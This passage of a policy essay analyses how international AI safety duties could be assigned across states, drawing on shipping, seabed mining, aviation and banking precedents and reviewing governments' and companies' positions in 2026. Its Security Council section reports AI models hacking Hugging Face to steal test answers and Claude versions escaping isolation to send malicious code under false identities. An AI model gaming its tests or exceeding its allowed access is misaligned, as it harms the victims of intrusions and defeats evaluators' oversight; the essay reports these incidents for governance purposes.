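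Other states can act on this problem, as they did after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill. The tanker, which flew the Liberian flag but belonged to an American oil group, broke up off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. French claimants sued in Chicago, where a court held the American parent company liable in 1984. In 1982, European governments agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. They now rank flags by how often inspectors detain the ships that fly them. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have generally ranked well, because a registry loses business if its customers' ships are often detained.

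France got its money by pursuing the company in control, and European ports improved safety by inspecting ships on arrival. Both methods could work on AI developers, but inspection would work less well, because an inspector in Rotterdam can hold an unsafe tanker until the owner repairs it, while nobody can do the same with a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

### The seabed opinion of 2011

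Deep-sea mining has a more deliberate way of choosing the responsible state. To mine the seabed beyond national waters, a private company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. Either state may refuse to sponsor it.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored a mining company in 2008 and then worried about the bill if something went wrong. It told the Authority that a developing state could end up "losing more than it actually has". The Authority asked the seabed chamber of ITLOS for advice, and the chamber replied unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). ("The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.)

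A sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the company has its contract. It must keep these rules up to date and be able to enforce the company's obligations. Its environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker. A private agreement with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may never see it. For AI, this would mean that a government could not rely only on a confidential testing agreement with a developer.

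The sponsor's liability is narrower than Nauru had feared. A state has to pay only if it failed in its own duty and the claimant proves that this failure caused damage. A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures owes nothing for its company's failures, even if the company cannot pay in full. The chamber recognised that this could leave victims without full compensation, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Where several states sponsor the same company, liability is normally joint and several, so a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

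The chamber held that the general duties apply equally to developed and developing states, so Nauru did not get a lighter standard for being poor. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker regulation, and sponsors "of convenience" would spread. The chamber allowed some flexibility on precaution, which states apply according to their scientific and technical capabilities. Under a similar AI rule, Brenna could not excuse a missing law by pointing to its budget, though its scientists might have to meet a lower standard than Halvia's.

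The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that owns the company Nauru sponsors and another that Tonga sponsors, has since found another way around the regime. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company soon announced it would seek permission through an American subsidiary, and the Authority opened an inquiry into possible breaches by its contractors, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts.

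The Nauruan company sued in June 2026 to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract (Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). The chamber made interim orders in July but has not ruled on the merits. In November, The Metals Company said it expected the American decision on a mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

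The chamber had worried about companies hiding behind small, poor states. The Metals Company instead turned to the United States, the most powerful state outside the treaty. If the United States also stayed out of an AI treaty, most frontier developers would already be based in a powerful state that the treaty didn't bind.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Jurisdictional certification is an international check of whether a state's rules and supervision meet a standard. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a version that would make it costly to work from a state outside the system:

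1. An International AI Organization (IAIO) sets minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state puts them into law and supervises its own companies. It might license large models, the firms that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has the right laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips.
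5. Optionally, a state has to apply these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

This makes it less important to pick a single responsible state. Lantern could sell in Corland only if both Halvia, which supervises its managers, and Brenna, where it trains, had certificates. If Lantern moved a training run to an uncertified country, it would lose its customers.

IAIO inspectors would examine Halvia's regulator rather than Lantern's models, so they would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A state without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The fifth step makes enforcement the default, because a government would need political effort to avoid punishing an uncertified state. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, others could follow in turn.

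They based the idea on three bodies that already assess states:

| Body | What it assesses | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other states, which can restrict its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How well a state carries out shipping treaties | Ports, which can detain or refuse its ships |
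| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A state's laws against money laundering, and whether they work | Banks and governments, which treat listed countries as risky |

None of the three can do much by itself. ICAO publishes its audit results, and the US aviation regulator separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards. In 2021 the regulator downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American flights but not add new ones, and Mexico changed its aviation law before regaining the higher rating in 2023. This is about the clearest evidence available. In shipping, it is difficult to separate the effect of IMO's audits from that of port inspections, which began decades earlier.

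The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments respond to this pressure. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still applied them poorly. An AI certificate would probably have a similar effect, producing new laws fairly quickly and competent supervision much more slowly.

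Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance treaties as the main exceptions. This supports their plan only indirectly. Trade treaties may work because their members want the trade, so their success does not prove that trade restrictions would make a safety treaty work.

### Problems with certification

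The system would struggle if a leading state refused the audit. American regulators give ICAO's standards much of their force, but in AI the United States is the main country that others would want checked. If it had no certificate, the other members would have to give up American models or abandon their own rule. They could not threaten to withhold chips, since American companies design most of them. The FATF has been lenient with the United States. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list.

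Poorer states could reasonably call this discrimination, because most of the countries on that list have been developing ones. Practical help would address part of the complaint. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. Giving non-frontier states seats on the IAIO's board, as Trager and colleagues recommend, would address another part. Neither measure would help if the organisation were never willing to fail a powerful member.

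World trade law would allow some restrictions, judging by a dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted the aim but found the scheme discriminatory, because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had required nearly identical rules everywhere. The United States then began to accept different methods that protected turtles equally well, and the appeal body upheld the revised scheme in 2001. An AI certificate would have a better chance of being upheld if it depended on whether a state's supervision works, rather than on whether the state had copied another country's law. However, the appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a dispute might never get a final ruling.

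Tracing AI in goods would be much harder than tracing shrimp. Suppose an engineer in Corland uses an uncertified model to improve the design of a car door. The finished door shows no sign of the model, and the engineer may not have told anyone about using it. A ban on every product made with the model's help would be unenforceable, or would fall mainly on companies that disclosed using it. Corland could more realistically restrict direct sales of the model, government purchases and cloud services that run it. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects, and each one can go to only one buyer at a time.

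### Sharing the responsibility

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International shows why one state is not always enough. The bank had its holding company in Luxembourg, ran its business from London, kept a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and, by the end, belonged mostly to Abu Dhabi. No regulator saw the whole bank, which hid an enormous fraud until authorities closed it in 1991. The next year, the Basel Committee of bank regulators agreed that one capable home authority should supervise each international banking group as a whole. If no authority did so, other countries could restrict the group or keep it out.

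That would make Halvia Lantern's lead supervisor. Halvia would require the safety framework, read the test results, order a halt if necessary and tell Aldora about any intrusion there. Brenna would make data centres identify their large customers, and would carry out Halvia's halt order if Lantern ignored it. Corland could refuse to admit the model if Halvia had no proper law. Dovia would step in if Lantern moved its head office to escape supervision.

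The drawback is that developers would have to duplicate work. They already face different incident deadlines in Europe, California and New York. If Halvia, Brenna and Corland each wanted their own tests, Lantern might have to prepare three versions of the same report. The three states' orders could also conflict. Corland might demand that Lantern publish a security flaw while Halvia wanted it kept secret until Lantern had fixed it. Marwala proposes "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model, which would at least allow several governments to use one file.

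A lead supervisor reduces the duplication but may be lenient with a company that employs many of its citizens. Under EU data protection law, Ireland leads on Meta because Meta has its European headquarters there. In 2023 the Irish regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The board of European regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. A similar right to challenge Halvia would help Corland if Halvia had agreed to it in advance.

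Brenna might still assume that Halvia had read Lantern's test results when nobody had. Joint and several liability, as the chamber described it for states that sponsor seabed mining, would give Brenna a reason to ask Halvia about the results. Halvia would have to send them so that another government could review them, or explain why it could not.

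## What part would states without frontier developers play?

States without frontier developers could supervise the data centres and suppliers that developers depend on, set conditions for buying models, and report incidents that affect them. Few have the powers or staff to do all this today, and most would want access to models and computing power in return. Earlier treaties suggest that rich countries keep promises of this kind more reliably when they owe a specific sum for a specific purpose than when they owe only general cooperation.

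Most UN members have no frontier developers, so a duty to regulate them would require almost nothing of those states. Burundi could sign up to the model article, pass a short law and never use it. Other governments would learn little from consent that required so little, and a long list of such members could make a treaty look stronger than it was. Their consent would mean more if the treaty also required contributions that these states can make.

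The number of states without a frontier developer depends on the definition. If every Seoul signatory counts as one, 187 UN members have none headquartered there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts a country as having one only if a developer based there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By that stricter test, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also lack a frontier developer, although companies from all four signed at Seoul.

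### What these states have to offer

Many states belong in several rows of this table. Japan, for example, has equipment makers, a large market and ministries that buy AI.

| What the state has | Examples | What it could undertake | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Malaysia, Ireland | Register large sites, make operators identify big customers, carry out another state's halt order | Officials see the computing but not the model |
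| Chip or equipment makers | Netherlands, Japan | Record buyers, and withhold exports from states that refuse supervision | Slow, and expensive for the exporter |
| A large market | India, Brazil | Admit only models whose developers publish a safety framework | No hold over internal models |
| Public bodies that use AI | Singapore, Australia | Buy only from developers that supply test results | Covers only sales to government |
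| None of these on any scale | Burundi, Tuvalu | Keep a contact point, report incidents, legislate in advance | Very few staff |

The Malaysian state of Johor has one of the largest clusters of data centres in Southeast Asia. If Malaysia agreed to supervise them, it would have to decide which ones to cover. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. But if each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 1,000 of them would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A site with 10,000 chips would need between nine and ten months, and one with 30,000 would need just over three months. Malaysia could therefore start at 10,000 chips and exempt small operators, provided it counted linked sites together so that developers couldn't avoid supervision by splitting a training run between them.

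The Netherlands has a stronger but blunter tool. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it to sell them to China. A ban like this takes years to affect anyone's models, and the exporter loses the sales. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a UN member and could not join a UN treaty. But it has followed the limits of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, without being able to join, so it might do the same with a treaty on AI.

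India could refuse to let anyone sell a frontier model there without a published safety framework. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a dispute among researchers over whether such conditions change the models themselves. Some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which costs little once the model exists. Others think measures like those in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that meets them for Europe has met them for everyone. If the second view is right, India would gain more by copying European conditions than by inventing its own.

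Governments can also set conditions as buyers, which usually takes no new law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets, and requires tests before a system goes into use and after a major model update. Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must ask whether they can shut a system down without it resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Barbados buys too little software to impose such tests alone, but it could ask for the answers a supplier has already given Japan.

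States with nothing in the first four rows can still send nil returns and report what foreign models do on their territory. They can also legislate before a developer arrives, since a developer looking for a lenient headquarters might need little more than an address. Landlocked Mongolia, for example, opened a ship registry in 2003 and ran it from Singapore. A very short law could bar anyone based in the country from training a model above the threshold until parliament has set up a supervisor. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires members without a chemical industry to pass laws against chemical weapons.

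Small states could also share a supervisor. Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Saint Lucia and three other Caribbean countries have a joint aviation regulator because none of them could easily staff one alone.

### What twenty jurisdictions have built so far

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* provides the most detailed evidence on these states. In June and July 2026, five researchers collected and coded the rules of the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They selected the jurisdictions for their spread across regions and levels of influence, not at random.

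They read each law, guideline, strategy and bill in full, and kept those that defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it. They then sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. This produced 382 provisions in 101 documents:

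- Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.
- Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those reach the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's. (The paper's abstract credits only the EU.)
- Of 127 prohibitions, 90 are about how people use AI and 24 about what a system can do. More than half give no indication of who would notice a breach.
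- Only 27 provisions deal with reporting serious incidents, and just three of them state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that tests AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most capable in the world, yet it has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The existing bodies would make a treaty somewhat easier to implement, because Britain and Japan could give legal powers to the testers they already have instead of building a new body.

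Incident reporting would need more work. India, Israel and South Korea mostly send reports through older channels for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime, and the conditions that trigger a report have not changed. An intrusion like the one in Australia, where the agent took no personal data and caused no outage, might meet none of those conditions.

These counts cover documents, not practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may be stricter than its lack of binding rules suggests. The researchers also based their categories partly on European law, which helps the EU score well. They recorded which bodies have a mandate, but not whether they have the staff or money to use it.

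Most UN member states are probably less prepared than the countries in this sample. South Africa, a G20 economy, had no rules that qualified, because its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April. Enforcement is also a worry in Malaysia, which the researchers did not cover. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi in February that rules are only "strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)).

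### A bargain that trades safety duties for access

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva has proposed a reason for such states to join. In Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, the model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common standards for the few banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system and left most other banking rules to each country. An AI agreement would have three layers:

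1. A binding core would cover loss of control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models above a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones.
2. Voluntary cooperation would cover testing methods, formats for incident reports and documentation.
3. Each state would decide everything else for itself, including rules on content, data and industrial policy.

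Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject the agreement's core if the states with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The agreement would therefore also promise help adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public money for fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

Other recent proposals are similar. The UN's scientific panel on AI advised in November that countries can benefit from existing or adapted models without building frontier ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The next day, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of AI chips. The summit's Call to Action urged the same groups to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral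 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), but this appeal does not itself create a fund.

Promising these states access to models and computing could conflict with the binding core. A promise to share the most capable open models would undermine a rule against helping people make biological weapons. A shared pool of chips could also be used to train frontier models. Both problems shrink if the promise covers only models and computing well below the threshold. For example, a pool of 1,000 chips could adapt open models for dozens of ministries and universities but would take years to train a frontier model. Renting the pool at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $17.5 million a year.

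### How well earlier bargains held

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. The original 1987 text let developing countries that used little of the controlled gases delay each cut by ten years. China and India still did not join, because they did not want to pay for replacing cheap refrigerants with expensive ones. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, starting with up to $240 million for three years. China joined the amended treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

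The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. Seven developing and seven developed countries govern it together. It has since paid out several billion dollars, and every UN member has joined the treaty. Developing countries had to end nearly all production of CFCs, the best-known of the gases, by 2010. On the whole, both sides kept their promises, though in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

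The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, contains a vaguer promise. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them. In return, Article IV gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of it. The treaty set no amount or timetable and created no fund. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps around 150 countries, often with cancer treatment, farming or water supplies, but relies on voluntary contributions for most of this work.

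Exporting countries also tightened their controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty, and gave it better terms than many members had. Stauffacher writes that much of the Global South believes the bargain has delivered less than it promised. That seems fair, although cost is also a large part of why so few developing countries have nuclear power stations.

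An AI treaty could copy the fund quite closely by paying for the duties it creates. A duty desk, a register of data centres and a few officials who can read test results all have a price, and someone can check whether they exist. "Access to AI" has no obvious price, so the drafters would need to define it in countable units, such as chip-hours per year.

The grace period would transfer less well. It would suit the register, but delaying the rules for developers by ten years would create the havens that the seabed judges warned about in 2011. A state without a developer also has nothing to phase out, so it would gain little from extra time.

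Bargaining power is a larger difference. If China and India had stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, their growing use of CFCs could have offset much of other countries' cuts, which gave rich countries a selfish reason to pay. Tuvalu staying outside an AI treaty would not make frontier models more dangerous. Malaysia, the Netherlands and India could probably get good terms for joining, while Tuvalu's best chance is to negotiate as part of a group.

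### What universal membership would add

Joining would give a state a claim to help write the rules, which is what most of these governments say they want. At the General Assembly in September, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). She also argued at the November summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

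Delegates made similar demands at the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Bangladesh's delegate objected to standards "developed by a few and applied to many". Brazil's wanted developing countries to be more than "rule takers". Pakistan's linked having a say to having capacity: "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." If these governments helped to write a safety rule, it would be harder to dismiss as the work of a rich countries' club.

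Universal membership would also deny developers a haven, but for training, only some countries' absence would matter, because few could supply the chips and electricity for a frontier run at short notice. A treaty that included all of those few would be hard to evade, even if fifty other countries never signed. The exception is that a developer could base its headquarters in almost any country.

The incident data these states would add is easier to underrate. People use frontier models nearly everywhere, so failures can come to light far from the developer. Suppose that Peru, Kenya and Latvia each report a minor intrusion by the same company's agent. No single report would justify an international alarm, but together they would suggest a fault in the model. The mapping found no rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions requiring anyone to combine reports across developers. A UN office could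 combine them if states described incidents in the same way, which Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for in September (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

States without frontier developers may also put some pressure on host states through their numbers. Leaders of 135 countries raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly this year, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Finland and Norway called for independent testing before release, with the support of 22 leaders, and Finland's minister said that the Barbados summit had heeded their call (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*).

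However, a treaty does not bind states that refuse to join it, no matter how many others do. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

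### What it would cost

The more governments have to agree, the weaker the text is likely to be, and states without developers do not agree among themselves. Jahangir and Hendrix's collection of speeches shows how far apart they are:

- Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wants a UN convention on AI, and wants it soon.
- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised "to not regulate preemptively".
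- Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."
- Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

A text that all four could accept might include very little about holding back a model. At the July dialogue, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry warned that a single standard could produce a "lowest common denominator outcome". A narrow core reduces this risk, because Argentina can oppose most AI regulation and still object to AI helping anyone with a biological weapon.

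Negotiating in blocs would help small states but could tie the safety rules to other disputes. The G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members. If it made access a condition of every safety duty, each disagreement about money would hold up the safety rules. Some governments already link AI to other interests. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister mentioned cobalt, a proposed capacity-building fund and the digital divide in the same speech, and South Africa's foreign minister also connected AI rules to Africa's minerals. These demands are reasonable, but they could slow a treaty on biological weapons and loss of control.

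The reporting burden is more manageable. A one-page nil return might take an official a few days, mostly spent telephoning data-centre operators. But a small foreign ministry already owes reports under many other treaties, and each new one takes time from the same two or three people. States could ask a regional body to file one report for several members, and the secretariat could pre-fill each form with last year's answers so that officials only had to correct them.

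### Equal duties and unequal influence

A treaty can impose the same duties on every member and still mainly reflect the interests of a few. The Council of Europe's AI convention is open to countries worldwide. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income countries. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. If either joins now, it will accept the same duties as Norway without having helped to shape them.

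Expertise is also unequal. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the Geneva dialogue that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. She said, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." If only American and Chinese officials have run the tests, other states can vote on a threshold but can't easily argue about where it should be.

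More votes would help only a little with the second half of that problem. Under the model article, a change to the Annex takes effect unless a third of the Parties object. With 193 Parties, 65 states could block a change, and Africa alone has 54. On paper, this gives countries without developers a lot of power. Host states would probably not accept it without a safeguard, such as the rule the Montreal Protocol adopted in 1990. Under that rule, if members cannot agree on a change to the limits, the change needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

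**Seats on the body that reviews the thresholds** would probably matter more, because most governments would accept its recommendations without repeating its work. Stauffacher would give the review to the UN's scientific panel, which has members from many regions. An even split of seats, like the ozone fund's, would suit a committee that handles money. To review thresholds, the panel would also need the test results. Otherwise, members from countries such as Kenya and Peru would be judging evidence that a company or host state had selected for them. All members should therefore have the right to see the safety institutes' findings, under the same secrecy rules.

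**Funding participation** would cost the least of the three. A researcher from the Indian Institute of Technology could not attend the July session because she did not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her statement. Nobody came forward when the chair called Botswana, Togo and Oman to speak, though the reasons may have been trivial, since Austria and Bulgaria also missed their turns. Still, a delegation of two cannot cover parallel meetings, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records demands for more than symbolic participation.

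If a trip costs $5,000, bringing two officials from each of 100 countries to two meetings a year would cost $2 million. To judge a test of a model's biological knowledge, a government also needs somebody who works on the subject between meetings. That person's salary would be a sensible first expense for the fund.

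## Would the states that host the developers accept any of this?

The United States would almost certainly refuse a binding duty to require safety frameworks, at least under President Trump. China wants the UN to lead on AI but has not offered to limit its own developers. France and Canada have gone furthest of the six host states, but they are home to only two of the twenty Seoul signatories. A UN register, national reports and a treaty could all start without the United States, but the treaty would not cover most of the companies that matter.

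### What each side told the Security Council

Governments and companies set out their positions most directly on 23 September 2026, at a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on frontier AI. France called the meeting as that month's Council president, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in an article five weeks later, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He began with that summer's break-ins. In July, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also should have had no internet access, entered a company's systems and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

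The Council deals with threats to international peace, and a security failure at a company is not obviously one. France argued in response, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council had accepted a similar argument in 2004, when it adopted resolution 1540. Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to the Xinhua journalist 谭.

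Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned against a "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to set its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The United States and Russia can each veto a binding Council decision, so after that exchange it seems the Council will not adopt one.

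The company executives asked for more than the US government was offering. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted shared tests, a way for states to verify each other's commitments, and notification of incidents that affect global security. Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July attack, proposed making companies share full agent traces, which are records of each step an agent took.

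Xinhua's account of these speeches contains no request for a law on safety frameworks or for an international body that could stop a model. National reports and one narrow treaty would cover most of what Altman and Amodei asked for. Altman did say that accountable governments must help shape the biggest choices about AI, which "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). None of the four speakers was a Chinese executive, although France had also invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements.

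Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for more on 24 November, though only governments can adopt what he proposed. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and for companies to be held accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines already are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

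### Where the six host states stand

| Host state | Seoul signatories | Signed the Paris Call | What it would probably accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | No | Voluntary pledges at home, incident warnings to selected governments |
| China | 3 | No | A UN process, and duties that bind the United States equally |
| South Korea | 2 | No | Reporting, and duties close to its own law |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | No | Reporting; little sign either way on binding duties |
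| Canada | 1 | Yes | Most of it |
| France | 1 | Yes | Most of it, through the EU |

**The United States** has consistently opposed UN governance of AI, but its position on regulation has been less consistent. In June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and offered partnerships between free-market economies as an alternative to global rules (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. A week later Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with six developers.

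Trump's tone had softened by November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). These remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means promises by companies. They leave some room for exchanging information about incidents, which Trump has already agreed to do with China, but almost none for a treaty that would require Congress to legislate.

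**China** is easier to draw into talks than into binding commitments. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and in 2025 its premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But supporting a UN process requires little of China and wins it goodwill from developing countries. China stayed out of both the leaders' call for mandatory testing in September and the Paris Call in November, so there is still no public example of it accepting a limit on what DeepSeek or Zhipu may build.

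China's record on chemical weapons is more encouraging. It has hosted hundreds of international inspections of its chemical industry under a treaty that opens American plants to the same inspectors. It might well accept similar terms for AI, but it is much less likely to restrain its own companies under a treaty that the United States has refused to join.

**France** largely takes its AI rules from the European Union. The AI Act already covers Mistral, and because the Act sets common rules for the whole bloc, the EU itself would probably have to negotiate and join any treaty that affected those rules. That would slow France down but also bring in 26 other countries. The EU's leadership sounds willing. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for tighter rules on frontier models (Euronews' *Discours sur l'état de l'Union* (2026)).

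Five days later Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards on their tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. They asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted practical solutions to follow (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

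**Canada** signed the Paris Call, and its prime minister's office published the text the same day as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Canada has few such standards for frontier models. The last government's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, so Canada would have to pass a new law before it could carry out the model article.

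**South Korea** hosted the summit that produced the commitments and has since passed the AI Basic Act. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke at an earlier Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, when South Korea held the Council's presidency (United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*). The **United Arab Emirates** joined the ministers' statement on shared thresholds in 2024, but its plans depend on American chips, so it has good reason not to oppose Washington openly. Neither country is on the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories. Their absence may have more to do with the short notice for joining a French initiative than with what either would accept at the UN.

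### The companies' proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published ideas for slowing down. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. It would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

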